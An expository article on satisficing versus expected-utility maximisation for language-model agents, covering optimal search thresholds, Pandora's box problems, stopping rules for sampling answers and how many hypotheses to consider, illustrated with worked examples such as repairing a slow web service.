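# Choosing one option at a time versus maximising expected utility in AI agents

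## What separates taking options one at a time from maximising expected utility?

Decision theory studies how an agent (a person, firm or computer program) should choose when it cannot be sure of the outcome. The standard rule is to maximise expected utility, which means multiplying the value of each possible result by its probability, adding these up for each option, and picking the option with the highest total. In the 1940s and 1950s the American economist and psychologist Herbert Simon described another way of choosing, which he called satisficing, where the agent looks at options in turn and takes the first that is good enough. He thought this was much closer to what people and organisations do.

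Both ideas apply to language-model agents, programs in which a language model reasons, acts through tools such as a command line, reads the results and repeats this until the job is done. At each step, the agent may weigh several actions against each other or take the first one that looks acceptable. The difference can have serious consequences when the action is hard to undo.

### Options, hypotheses and utilities

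An option is an action or plan the agent could take, whether or not it thinks of it. A hypothesis is a way the world might be, or an explanation of what the agent has observed (decision theorists usually speak of "states"). Utility is a number for how much a result is worth to the agent. The expected utility of an option a is then

EU(a) = Σₛ P(s) × U(a, s)

where the sum runs over the hypotheses s, P(s) is the probability the agent gives to s, and U(a, s) is the utility of taking a if s is true. A maximiser picks the option with the highest EU among all those available.

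The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the probability of rain is 0.6. Taking it is worth 5 in any weather, while leaving it at home is worth 0 in rain and 10 in sunshine, so taking it has the higher expected utility, 5 to 4. If the utilities change from 5, 0 and 10 to 4, 2 and 8, the walker still ranks the outcomes in the same order, but leaving the umbrella at home now has the higher expected utility, 4.4 to 4. Utilities therefore have to record how much better one outcome is than another, not just their order.

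Much of the case for maximising expected utility rests on two theorems, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* states and discusses. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944 that if an agent's preferences among lotteries with known odds obey four axioms, then there is a utility function for which the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The axioms require that the agent can rank any two lotteries, that its rankings never run in a circle, that they respond smoothly to changes in the odds, and that they don't depend on whatever two lotteries have in common. Leonard Savage proved in 1954 that preferences obeying a longer list of axioms also determine a unique set of probabilities, which extends the result to choices where the odds aren't given.

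### A standard or a procedure

Neither theorem describes how an agent decides. An agent that obeys the axioms chooses "as though" it were maximising, as the economist Binmore (2017) puts it in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*. Several philosophers go further, arguing that the same preferences also fit a description on which the agent has incoherent degrees of belief and follows some other rule, so the fit of the expected-utility description does not show that anything inside the agent computes expected utilities.

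Expected utility can therefore serve as a standard for which option is best, given the agent's probabilities and values, or as a procedure for finding that option by listing all the options, calculating the expected utility of each and taking the highest. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, insists that the theory is only the standard and leaves open how an agent arrives at its choices. Simon drew a similar line between "substantive" rationality, which concerns whether the choice suits the agent's goals, and "procedural" rationality, which concerns whether the agent deliberated sensibly. *From substantive to procedural rationality* gives the example of finding the cheapest diet that meets a list of nutritional needs. Once the prices and needs are fixed, the right answer is the same no matter who is looking for it. Finding it with a tolerable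 amount of computing is a separate problem, and for some tasks, such as finding the shortest route through a large number of cities, an exhaustive search is infeasible.

Calculation also costs something, and Schwarz uses this to turn a common objection to the theory around. Suppose an agent can turn left, turn right, or sit down, work out the expected utility of each turn, and then take the better one. Schwarz sets it as an exercise to explain why one of the two plain turns generally has a higher expected utility than sitting down to calculate. The reasoning is short. The calculation ends in a left or a right turn anyway, so if it costs c,

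EU(calculate) = max{EU(left), EU(right)} − c

and that is always less than the value of making the better turn straight away. An agent that acts without calculating can do better by the very standard it did not compute.

An agent that skips the calculation still has to find the better option. Schwarz's ideal agent already knows everything that follows from its evidence, so it has nothing to calculate, but a real agent has to rely on a hunch. If the hunch is right with probability q, and the better option beats the worse by g, then calculating gains (1 − q) × g on average, and it is worthwhile only when that is more than c. If g is 9 and q is 0.95, calculating gains 0.45 on average, which is little reason to delay an urgent repair. Schwarz concludes that habits, plans and rules of thumb, which people often present as rivals to maximising expected utility, may be efficient ways of doing it.

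An agent can calculate expected utility in full only for toy problems. Schwarz imagines a robot with beliefs and desires about just 50 unrelated yes-or-no matters. Without shortcuts, it needs a probability and a utility for each of 2⁵⁰ combinations, or more than two quadrillion numbers. Savage wanted his theory kept to "small worlds", problems compact enough for the agent to examine every contingency in advance, and Binmore reports that he thought it "preposterous" to apply it anywhere else. This restriction matters here because both theorems assume that the options and hypotheses have already been listed. An agent whose list omits the best option will choose badly even if its preferences among the rest are flawless.

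### Good enough

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon began with the usual elements (alternatives, outcomes, probabilities and pay-offs) and added the subset of alternatives that the chooser "considers", now called the consideration set. This subset may be smaller than the set actually open to the chooser. Simon then observed that people often examine alternatives in sequence, and proposed that they take the first one they find satisfactory.

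Simon's main example is the sale of a house. The owner considers $15,000 an acceptable price and has to accept or refuse each offer before the next arrives. Simon used this to answer the objection that calling both $16,000 and $25,000 "satisfactory" ignores the fact that $25,000 is better. The seller may never have both offers to choose between. Simon also used chess to show how much effort this approach can save. He took two positions from the middle of a game and estimated that the next sixteen moves, eight by each player, could be played in about 10²⁴ legal ways. A player who looks only for a line leading to a clearly won position, and stops on finding one, could examine fewer than 100.

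The acceptance threshold is the standard an option has to reach (Simon called it the "aspiration level"). In Simon's account, it rises when good options are easy to find and falls when they are scarce, and an agent that finds nothing satisfactory may also widen its search and bring new options into the consideration set. The next section covers how high to set the threshold, which has exact answers in some cases.

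An economist might reply that satisficing is only maximisation with the cost of search included, since the agent keeps looking until another look costs more than it is likely to gain. In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon (1978) accepted that the two can coincide, as he had shown in the 1950s. But he objected that the agent would then need to estimate the costs and returns of further search, which an agent using a threshold doesn't have to do, in a situation already too complicated for it to work out the best choice. The lecture also describes two ways to settle for less than the optimum: finding the best solution to a simplified version of the problem, or finding a satisfactory solution to a more realistic one. Simon thought that neither was better in general.

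### Generating, evaluating, stopping

A choice can be split into three stages. The agent generates options, evaluates them, and at some point stops and acts. In Simon's summary of research on expert chess players, a strong player generates candidate moves from a large memory of familiar patterns, evaluates them by exploring selectively, seldom looking at as many as 100 branches, and stops when a move meets the player's aspirations for the position.

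A strict maximiser generates every available option, evaluates each by its expected utility, and stops when it has evaluated them all. A satisficing agent generates one option, compares it with the threshold, and either takes it or generates another. Many agents fall in between. Someone who lists three ideas and picks the best compares options as a maximiser does, but the list may be far too short.

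An agent can fail at each stage, either by omission, where a relevant option or hypothesis never enters the consideration set, or by misjudgement, where the agent considers an option but values it wrongly. Schwarz gives everyday examples of omission, such as forgetting the soap when you go to the shop, or walking along the highway because the nicer path through the park does not occur to you. You could have taken the path and would have preferred it, but you never considered it, even though your values were sound and you correctly evaluated the options you did consider.

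In a language-model agent, the code around the model, called the scaffold, gives the model a text containing the task, a description of the tools, and the actions and results so far. The model continues the text, usually with some reasoning, and finishes with an action, such as running a command or editing a file. The scaffold carries out the action, appends the result, and gives the whole text back to the model. The accumulated record is called the trace.

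In the basic design, the agent proposes one action per step, so from the outside it always appears to take options one at a time. This alone is not evidence of satisficing. Within a single step, the model can write out four possible repairs, estimate the odds of each and choose among them before issuing a command, or it can name one repair and go straight to it. The agent can also act to find something out, such as by reading a log, running a test or asking a person, and these options are easy to leave off a list of "fixes".

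### A slow service

Suppose an agent looks after a web service that has become slow. It could restart the service, which will restore normal speed unless the service is holding unsaved data in memory, in which case the restart destroys the data. It could roll the software back to the previous version, which fixes the problem if the latest release caused it and otherwise does nothing. Or it could ask the human operator whether a restart is safe, then restart if the answer is yes and roll back if not.

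Let a restored service be worth +10, lost data −50 and no change 0, and let asking cost 1 for the delay. A restart is safe with probability 0.8 and a rollback works with probability 0.7. If these two facts are independent of each other, the agent faces four hypotheses:

| Hypothesis | Probability | Restart | Roll back | Ask first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restart safe, rollback works | 0.56 | +10 | +10 | +9 |
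| Restart safe, rollback does nothing | 0.24 | +10 | 0 | +9 |
| Restart loses data, rollback works | 0.14 | −50 | +10 | +9 |
| Restart loses data, rollback does nothing | 0.06 | −50 | 0 | −1 |
| **Expected utility** | | **−2** | **7** | **8.4** |

The totals are quick to check:

- EU(restart) = 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−50) = −2
- EU(roll back) = 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7
- EU(ask) = 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 7 − 1 = 8.4

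Asking is the best option overall, even though under every hypothesis in the table some other action beats it by exactly 1. Its advantage appears only when the agent considers several hypotheses at once, because asking lets the agent act differently depending on which hypothesis is true.

An agent that works out only the most likely result of each action is effectively looking at only the top row. Restarting and rolling back both come out at +10, and asking appears to waste 1 because the agent can imagine only one answer. If it looks at restarting before rolling back, it restarts. Its regret, the value of the best available option minus the value of the one it chose, is 8.4 − (−2) = 10.4.

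A different agent considers all four hypotheses and has an acceptance threshold of 5. It considers restarting, correctly values it at −2, and rejects it. It then considers rolling back, correctly values it at 7, and accepts it. It never thinks of asking. Its regret is 8.4 − 7 = 1.4.

The agent that restarted omitted a hypothesis (that a restart might lose data), and the agent that rolled back omitted an option. They settled for less in the two ways Simon described. The first found the best solution to a simplified problem with no unsaved data, and the second found a satisfactory solution to a more realistic problem. The second approach gave the better result here, but that depends on the numbers. If the operator were asleep and asking reduced utility by 3 instead of 1, asking would be worth 6.4, rolling back would be the best option, and the agent with the threshold would lose nothing by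 stopping there.

An agent with no threshold that compared restarting with rolling back and took the better of the two would also lose 1.4, because its list of options leaves out asking. The threshold alone therefore does not explain the loss. A threshold of 8 would have made the satisficing agent turn down the rollback and keep looking, but whether it then thought of asking would depend on how it generates options.

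An agent that misjudges a possibility can issue the same command as one that overlooks it. Suppose an agent considers all three options and all four hypotheses, but puts the chance of losing data at 1 in 100 when it is really 1 in 5. By its own figures, restarting is worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 50 = 9.4, and asking is worth 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 7 − 1 = 8.97. So it restarts, and its regret is 10.4, the same as that of the agent that never considered data loss. Someone who saw only the commands could not tell the two agents apart, but the agents need different remedies. A reminder that restarts can destroy unsaved data might be enough to change the choice of the agent that overlooked the possibility. The agent that misjudged it has already considered data loss and needs a better estimate of the odds.

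## When is it best to stop at the first acceptable option?

Stopping at the first acceptable option can maximise expected utility when examining options takes time, money or other resources and the agent sets the right acceptance threshold. The theory of optimal search, which economists developed for problems such as looking for a job or the lowest price, shows how to find that threshold.

### Setting the threshold

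Suppose an agent can examine as many options as it likes. Each look costs c and reveals the value X of one option. The agent knows how values are spread in general but not what any particular option is worth until it looks, and it can always go back to the best option it has found. If that option is worth r, another look gains X − r when X is higher than r and gains nothing otherwise. The average gain is E[max(X − r, 0)], where E stands for the average over everything X might be. The agent should look again while this gain is more than c, so the right threshold is the r at which the two are equal:

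c = E[max(X − r, 0)]

Suppose option values are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and examining each option reduces the agent's payoff by 0.02. If the agent already has an option worth r, the next one has a 1 − r chance of being better, and when it is better, it is better by (1 − r)/2 on average. The expected gain from examining it is therefore (1 − r)²/2, which equals 0.02 when r = 0.8, so the agent does best to accept the first option worth at least 0.8. One option in five meets this threshold, so the agent examines five on average. The accepted option is worth 0.9 on average, and the five examinations subtract 0.1, leaving an expected payoff of 0.8. This equals the threshold because accepting an option worth exactly 0.8 and continuing to search have the same expected payoff.

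| Threshold | Options examined | Value accepted | Cost of looking | Net payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.04 | 0.71 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 0.975 | 0.4 | 0.575 |

An agent that settles for 0.5 loses 0.09, and one that holds out for 0.95 loses more than twice as much.

Examining a fixed number of options and taking the best does worse than taking the first one above the right threshold. The best of n options is worth n/(n + 1) on average, and the best number to examine is six, which gives 0.857 − 0.12 = 0.737 after subtracting the utility lost in examining them. An agent that examined 100 would lose 2 to find something worth about 0.99. A threshold does better because the agent can stop as soon as it finds a good option and otherwise keep looking. Here, taking the first option worth at least 0.8 is the plan with the highest expected utility, and Simon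 accepted that satisficing and maximising coincide in cases of this kind.

The formula accounts for only one more look. Lecture slides from Columbia University justify this for a finite list by working backwards from the last option. When one option is left, the formula is clearly right because only one look is possible. When two are left and the best so far is below r, the agent should look, since the expected gain from even a single look exceeds c. If the best so far is above r, the agent will stop after the next look whatever it finds, so the choice is again between one look and none, and the expected gain from one look is less than c. The same reasoning applies to three options, four, and so on.

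The argument holds only if the agent can return to an earlier option, which Simon's house seller cannot do. Suppose the seller must sell, has two offers left, and faces the same spread and cost. Waiting for the last offer is worth 0.5 − 0.02 = 0.48 on average, so the seller should accept the first offer if it is above 0.48.

### Options of different kinds

In practice, options differ in what they cost to examine and what they might be worth. In *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, the economist Martin Weitzman (1979) modelled them as closed boxes, each with its own opening cost and probability distribution of rewards, and asked in what order Pandora should open them if she can keep only one reward. She should give each box a threshold, which Weitzman called a "reservation price", and open the boxes from the highest threshold to the lowest. She should stop once the best reward she has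 found exceeds the threshold of every box still closed. The same formula is used for every box, and each threshold depends only on that box's cost and distribution of rewards, so she can rank the boxes without working through every possible sequence of openings.

Suppose an agent can have 3 for certain, or spend 0.5 to examine an option that pays 10 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing. The uncertain option is worth only 1 on average. Its threshold z solves 0.1 × (10 − z) = 0.5, so z = 5, which is higher than 3, and the agent should examine it first. One time in ten it finds 10, and otherwise it falls back on the 3:

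−0.5 + 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.2

An agent that ranks options by average value takes the option worth 3 and never looks at the other. It estimates both averages correctly but still loses 0.2 because it doesn't consider looking at the other option before choosing.

The slow web service from the previous section has the same structure. Restarting was worth −2 on average, the worst of the three options, and rolling back was worth 7. Asking the operator amounts to opening the "restart" box and reduces utility by 1. The box's threshold solves 0.8 × (10 − z) = 1, so z = 8.75. This is higher than 7, so the agent should investigate the restart before settling for the rollback. The threshold would still be 8.75 if a bad restart lost 5,000 instead of 50, because an agent that asks first never carries out a restart that would lose data. Weitzman notes that, in general, bad outcomes below the threshold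 have no effect on when to examine an option. Relying on this would be reckless if the operator's answer might be wrong, or if the agent might restart without asking.

Weitzman's own example shows that the best search order can be counterintuitive. A firm can develop a process called alpha, which saves 100 or 55 with equal probability, or one called omega, which saves 240 with probability 0.2 and otherwise nothing. With interest at 10% per period, starting with omega is worth 56.3 and starting with alpha 55.9, even though alpha costs less to develop (15 against 20), takes one period instead of two, and has the higher average saving. If the firm starts with alpha and gets only 55, it will want to try omega anyway, whereas a success with omega ends the search. If the firm can fund only one project, however, it should choose alpha, which is worth 55.5 on its own, against 19.7 for omega. An agent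 with a strict limit on how many options it can examine therefore can't simply follow the thresholds.

When every success is worth the same, an agent should rank each option by its chance of success divided by the time or money it takes, and try the highest first. For example, an agent looking for the cause of a fault should run a one-minute test with a 30% chance of finding it before a five-minute test with a 60% chance.

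Weitzman required Pandora to open a box before taking what is inside. Doval (2017), in *Whether or not to open Pandora's box*, dropped that requirement and found that both the order and the stopping point can change. An example from Hay, Russell and colleagues (2014), in *Selecting Computations*, shows why. Option A is worth −1.5 or 1.5 and option B is worth 0.25 or 1.75, each with equal probability. Examining either costs 0.2. The agent can take either option unexamined, or take a fallback of known value. If the fallback is worth 0, starting with A yields 1.05 on average and starting with B yields 1.01. If the fallback is worth 1, starting with B is better, at 1.20 against 1.14. No score computed for each option separately can give the right order in both cases.

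### The value of one more thought

Thinking about an option also takes time or computing and, like looking at it, may change the choice. In 1968 James Matheson and I. J. Good independently proposed choosing computations by how much they should improve the decision. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed the idea around 1990 and used it to control a program's search in the board game Othello. *Learning to select computations* (2017) defines their value of computation as the expected improvement in the final choice if the agent carries out a given computation and then continues in the best way, minus a penalty for all the computing involved. The agent should keep thinking while some computation has a positive value, and then act. The next section covers the special case of how many outcomes an agent should imagine when it has just two options to compare.

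This limits how much an agent should deliberate. Hay and colleagues prove that the best policy never uses more computations, on average, than the value of perfect information divided by the utility lost to each computation. If the agent with the slow service already knew which repairs would work, it would get 9.4 on average instead of the 7 it gets from rolling back. Perfect information is therefore worth 2.4, so if each computation reduces utility by 0.1, the agent should do no more than 24 on average. A single run can take longer, since the agent may keep finding conflicting evidence.

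The definition includes the words "continues in the best way" because a thought may be valuable only as the first of several. Suppose an agent has a quick repair worth 8. A full fix would be worth 10 if two independent conditions both hold, each with probability 0.5, and nothing otherwise. Checking a condition reduces utility by 0.2. If the agent considers the first check alone, it stops, because even a good result would raise the expected utility of the full fix only from 2.5 to 5, which is still below 8. But if the agent is prepared to make both checks, it has a one in four chance of finding that both conditions hold and gaining 2 by choosing the full fix, which is worth 0.5 on average. It always makes the first check but makes the second only half the time, so the checks reduce utility by 0.3 on average and the plan has a net gain of 0.2.

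Hay and colleagues call an agent that judges each computation on its own "myopic". They prove that whenever this agent thinks further, the best policy does too, so the agent can stop too soon but never too late. They also prove that if the agent would stop now and in every situation it could reach by thinking further, then stopping now is right. Looking one step ahead was therefore enough in the search with identical options, because once the best option found so far is above the threshold, it stays there whatever the agent finds next. The guarantee does not apply in the repair example, because a good result from the first check would make the second worth doing.

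A partial remedy is Hay and colleagues' "blinkered" policy, which can plan any number of computations provided they all concern the same option. It would find the two checks above. In simulations with 25 options, it clearly beat the myopic policy and the other methods they compared. Reducing the penalty for each computation soon stopped helping the myopic policy, because it reached a point where no single further computation could change its choice.

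Working out the value of a computation is itself a computation, so an agent that tried to justify every thought in advance would never start. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Devika Subramanian avoid this regress by applying the standard of expected utility to the agent's program rather than to each decision. A program is bounded optimal if no other program that the same machine can run would do better on average in the same environment. They also define an easier target, which a program meets if it matches the best one on sufficiently hard problems when given a machine that is faster by some fixed factor. A program that takes the first option above a fixed threshold can be bounded optimal without ever computing an expected utility, because its designer or its training has already set the threshold. In *Resource Rationality*, the philosopher Thomas Icard (2023) stresses that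 such judgements depend on a given account of what is good for the agent and of the limits it works under.

*Discovering Rational Heuristics for Risky Choice* (Krueger, Callaway and colleagues, 2022) tested whether rules such as stopping at the first acceptable option emerge without being built in. Its task offers six gambles, each with a payoff for each of four possible outcomes, and the player pays a fee to uncover any payoff. An algorithm approximated the best policy in 50 versions of the task. One of the strategies it found was to satisfice by looking only at payoffs under the most likely outcome and taking the first gamble whose payoff there was high enough. It used this strategy less when the stakes were higher. The 2,368 human participants used much the same strategies and adjusted them in similar ways, but they generally gathered too little information.

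Language models seem poor at dividing a limited amount of reasoning between tasks. *Thinking Hard, Not Smart* (Fan, Cheng et al., 2026) tested seven models on exams of 5, 10 or 20 mathematics questions. Each exam showed the points for every question and had a single allowance of reasoning tokens (the chunks of text a model writes). The models mostly worked through the questions in order. In the 20-question exams, later questions tended to get less effort (a correlation of −0.48), while the correlation between a question's points and the effort spent on it was only 0.11. When told to plan, the models spread their effort more evenly but didn't direct it to the questions worth most. Five of the models were open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and the other two were previews of DeepSeek-V4, so the strongest models of late 2026 may do better.

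There is some evidence that stronger models benefit when the scaffold makes the decision explicit. *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) describes an agent that reasons separately about which further work is worth doing. The agent beat direct control in every matched comparison at the main budget settings, across three frontier models and four benchmarks. It also kept improving with larger budgets, while direct control often levelled off.

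### When the agent doesn't know what is out there

The threshold of 0.8 is right only if values range from 0 to 1. If they range from 0 to 2, the agent accepts an option too early and nets 1.37, whereas a threshold of 1.72 would have netted 1.72. If they range from 0 to 0.7, no option reaches 0.8 and the agent searches forever. Simon's satisficing agent would avoid this endless search because it lowers its threshold when good options are scarce.

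An agent can also learn the spread as it searches. *Learning while Searching for the Best Alternative* (Adam, 1999) showed that thresholds remain optimal for a large class of learning rules, although they change with what the agent finds. Researchers have recently applied this to language models. A common way to get a better answer is to generate a fixed number N, score each with a second model trained to predict human preferences (a reward model), and keep the best. Each answer is a box that takes computation to open, and fixing N in advance is like examining a fixed list.

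Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi (2025), in *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization*, use the threshold formula with a spread estimated from the scores so far. A few scores are weak evidence of how good the best answers get, so their method uses the highest threshold plausibly consistent with them. This keeps the agent searching while it has few scores. On 200 prompts and four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the method needed 15 to 35% fewer answers than a fixed N to reach the same quality, except for the least demanding targets.

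Wan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *BEACON*, start with three answers, update an estimate of the average and variability of the scores after each further one, and stop when the expected gain from another falls below its cost. They compared this with always generating 32 answers, on competition-style mathematics problems:

| Model | Accuracy, one answer | Accuracy, best of 32 | Accuracy, stopping rule | Answers generated with stopping rule |
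|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 20.0% | 33.4% | 32.8% | 15.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 43.0% | 55.2% | 54.0% | 6.5 |
| Grok-3-Mini | 89.0% | 95.5% | 94.8% | 5.0 |

Stopping at the first acceptable answer lowers accuracy by about one percentage point or less and avoids generating between half and five-sixths of the answers. The models tested are small or older, and in both papers the agent sees a reward model's score, not the answer's true value. If the reward model overrates some bad answers, a longer search is more likely to find one.

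Where answers are short enough to compare directly, an agent can instead generate several and take a majority vote. In *Optimal Bayesian Stopping for Efficient Inference of Consistent LLM Answers*, Huang, Ma and Zhou (2026) show how much it helps to know how often the model gives each answer, even without knowing which answer is the most common. For a question with two possible answers, they calculate how many votes ahead one answer must be before the agent can stop, confident enough that the model produces that answer more often. For 95% confidence, the lead must be 2 votes if the model gives its more common answer 90% of the time, 4 if 70%, and 15 if 55%. With more possible answers, the exact calculation soon becomes unmanageable. Huang and colleagues prove that it is asymptotically as good to count only the votes for the leader, the runner-up and all other answers combined, because the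 difference in samples becomes negligible as the required confidence approaches certainty.

A language model can follow Weitzman's rule if it is given the probabilities. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026) tested Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 100 Pandora's Box problems. When the model was given the probabilities and allowed to reason first, it followed the optimal policy 94% of the time. Without either of these, it seldom did. This result shows that the model can do the reasoning, but not whether it would estimate the probabilities well, and agents are rarely given them in practice.

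### When options resemble one another

Weitzman's rule also assumes that an agent learns nothing about the other boxes by opening one. In the extreme opposite case, every box has the same value, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The agent learns that value from the first box, so it should accept that box and stop. An agent with a threshold of 0.8 will instead reject the first box four times in five, and keep paying to open others with the same value.

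When an agent's plans all rest on the same mistaken assumption, generating more of them adds little, and the agent needs a plan from a different source. Majority voting has the same weakness because it picks the answer a model gives most often. If that answer is wrong, more samples only make the agent more confident in it.

Weitzman doubted that any simple rule would cover related options, but suggested opening boxes earlier if they reveal something about many others. *Pandora's AI Model Routing Box* (Fisch, Trivedi and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) describes an approximate method for a system that decides which of several models should answer a question. The system can use extra resources to get a better estimate of how well any model would do. On a hard question all the models tend to do worse than predicted, so after each estimate the system revises its expectations for the rest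 and recomputes their thresholds.

The score was regret plus the cost of the estimates, averaged over a range of prices, so lower is better. In a test of choosing between models that look up documents in different collections, the thresholds scored 0.118, compared with 0.150 for never paying for an estimate and 0.141 for always paying. In a test with more than 100 models, many of them near-copies of one another, the thresholds scored 0.386, never paying scored 0.393 and always paying scored 2.356. Much of the gain comes from checking only when the options look close. A simple rule that did this scored 0.128 and 0.389 in the same two tests, although its number of checks was taken from the thresholds.

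### When the costs are wrong

The cost c has to cover everything used in considering another option, including the work of judging it. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, note that comparisons of methods for generating extra answers rarely count the cost of selecting among them. Suppose generating an option costs 0.02 and checking it costs 0.06, so the true cost is 0.08 and the right threshold is 0.6. An agent that counts only the cost of generating keeps its threshold at 0.8 and nets 0.5 instead of 0.6.

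Selection can also fail and leave the agent with nothing. In programming tasks, Yang and colleagues recovered 61 submissions at no extra cost by keeping an answer the agent already had when the judging step failed. Weitzman's Pandora always has this fallback, because she can take the best reward she has found so far.

The agent should also base its threshold on what each look costs its user. If developers penalised long runs during training more heavily than users would want, the agent could act as though each look costs 0.125 and set its threshold at 0.5. If a look really costs the user 0.02, the user then gets 0.71 on average instead of 0.8. But an agent with the correct cost would choose the same threshold if it believed that values ran only from 0 to about 0.66. An observer who knows only the threshold therefore cannot tell whether the agent overestimates the cost of looking or underestimates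 what it might find.

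## How many hypotheses does an agent need to consider before acting?

An agent that has listed its options still has to decide which is best, and that depends on which hypothesis is true. It usually can't consider every hypothesis, but it can sample a few, with likelier ones coming up more often, and take the action that does best across them. In *One and Done?*, Vul, Goodman and colleagues (2014) found that the resulting decisions are surprisingly little worse than those from the full calculation, provided that all mistakes are about equally bad.

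The researchers wanted to explain a pattern in human judgement. When people hear that a cake has been in the oven for 45 minutes and have to guess its total baking time, their guesses are spread out much as real baking times are. If everyone averaged over all they knew about cakes, the guesses would bunch together. The spread looks more as if each person had thought of one or two cakes.

### One imagined state

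Suppose an agent has to turn left or right and exactly one turn is correct. Its beliefs favour one of them with probability p, somewhere between 0.5 and 1. An agent that does the full calculation always takes the favoured turn and is right with probability p. (This assumes that its beliefs are accurate, so that what it believes with probability 0.7 is true 70% of the time.)

A sampling agent imagines k states, each an independent draw from its beliefs, and takes the turn that is correct in most of them. If q is the probability that this is the favoured turn, then

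accuracy = q × p + (1 − q) × (1 − p)

With one imagined state, q = p and the accuracy is p² + (1 − p)². The gap from the full calculation is widest at p = 0.75, where the agent is right 62.5% of the time instead of 75%. The gap narrows as p approaches 0.5, where even the full calculation is barely better than a guess, and as p approaches 1, where the first state the agent imagines almost always gives the right answer. With three imagined states, q is the chance that at least two favour the better turn, which is 3p² − 2p³.

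The agent doesn't know p in advance. If every value from 0.5 to 1 is equally likely, its average accuracy with one state is

2 × ∫ [p² + (1 − p)²] dp = 2/3

with the integral running from 0.5 to 1. The same calculation for three states gives 0.70, and for any odd k it gives 3/4 − 1/(4(k + 2)). An even number is no better than the odd number below it, because the extra state can only create ties. Guessing is right half the time and the full calculation three quarters of the time, so one imagined state captures two thirds of the possible gain and three capture four fifths. Getting within one percentage point of the full calculation takes 23.

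### When imagining takes time

The previous section covered the cost of examining further options. Imagining further states has a cost too, because the agent could spend the time on other decisions. Let a correct choice be worth +1 and a wrong one −1, and let acting take T times as long as imagining one state. The agent then earns its average payoff once every T + k units of time:

| States imagined | Accuracy | Average payoff | Earned per 100 units of time, T = 5 | Earned per 100 units of time, T = 20 |
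|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (guess) | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.333 | 5.6 | 1.59 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 5.0 | 1.74 |
| 5 | 0.714 | 0.429 | 4.3 | 1.71 |

On these averages, considering one state beats considering three when T is below 9, and three beats five until T reaches 25. Vul and colleagues tried a range of ratios and report that one state is best below 10. They speculate that a ratio near 10 is reasonable for laboratory experiments on people, where a trial lasts a few seconds and considering a hypothesis might take a few hundred milliseconds. If mistakes carry no penalty, there is even less reason to think. Guessing is best until T reaches 3 (Vul and colleagues give 2 as the minimum), and considering one state is best from 3 to 39.

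Fixing k in advance is wasteful, since an agent that plans to imagine five states can stop if the first three favour the same action. Vul and colleagues therefore tried two other stopping rules. Under the first, the agent stops when one action is ahead by a set number of states, as in the voting rule in the previous section. Under the second, it stops when one action is favoured by a set number of states in total. With the best thresholds, the average number of states hardly changed, and the agent earned slightly more, mainly when imagining a state took little time.

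The case for imagining only one state is weaker when an agent has more actions to choose from. If one of N actions is correct and every way of dividing the probability among them is equally likely, an agent that imagines one state is right 2/(N + 1) of the time. With four actions that is 0.40, against 0.52 for the full calculation and 0.25 for guessing, so imagining one state achieves 55% of the possible gain over guessing. With 32 actions it achieves only 31%. Vul and colleagues found that with more actions, the best number of states to imagine also rises faster as imagining each one takes less effort, reaching 75 in the range they tested. Even with 32 actions, though, one state was best over a wide range of amounts of effort.

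A "sample" is an exact, independent draw from the agent's beliefs, and producing one can take a lot of calculation. A language model that reasons for several pages to reach a single diagnosis of a problem has, in this sense, drawn one sample. The result concerns how many samples an agent needs, so it doesn't support shortening the reasoning that produces each one.

### A rare, large loss

All of this assumes that one wrong choice is as bad as another. Suppose instead that an action gains 1 with probability 0.99 and loses 1,000 with probability 0.01, while doing nothing is worth 0. The action's expected utility is

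0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 1,000 = −9.01

so the agent should leave it alone. An agent that takes whichever choice is right in most of the states it imagines will almost always go ahead, and imagining more states only makes this more certain, because acting really is better in 99% of them. Counting states works only when the stakes are equal. Otherwise the agent has to average the utilities.

Averaging is also not enough if the agent samples too few states. An agent that imagines only one state will miss the loss 99 times in 100, value the action at +1 and wrongly take it. The other time, it will value the action at −1,000. These estimates average −9.01, the action's expected value, so the method is unbiased even though it nearly always leads to the wrong choice. The agent would need to imagine 69 states for an even chance of seeing the loss at least once, and 299 for a 95% chance.

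Vul and colleagues acknowledge the problem, using Russian roulette as their example. The fatal outcome is not very rare, with a probability of one in six, but Lieder, Griffiths and Hsu calculate in *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making reflects rational use of cognitive resources* that an agent would still need 51 samples to refuse the game 99.99% of the time. It would need almost 700,000 samples to have an even chance of considering a one-in-a-million disaster.

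People seem to think harder when more is at stake. Vul and colleagues analysed 25 published studies in which people repeatedly guessed which of two outcomes would come next, and used those guesses to estimate how many samples people were drawing. The number rose with the amount of money that better choices would have earned (a correlation of 0.61 on logarithmic scales). Thinking harder when the stakes are high helps only if the agent knows they are high before it has imagined what could go wrong.

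### Drawing hypotheses by what is at stake

Lieder and colleagues propose that an agent should change which outcomes it imagines, not just how many. In their method, utility-weighted sampling, the chance of imagining an outcome o depends on both its probability p(o) and the size of its utility u(o), measured as a gain or loss compared with not acting:

q(o) ∝ p(o) × |u(o)|

Here q(o) is the chance of imagining o, and the symbol ∝ means "in proportion to". This makes extreme outcomes come up too often, so the agent corrects for it by giving each imagined outcome a weight of 1/|u(o)| when it averages:

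estimate = Σ [u(oⱼ) / |u(oⱼ)|] ÷ Σ [1 / |u(oⱼ)|]

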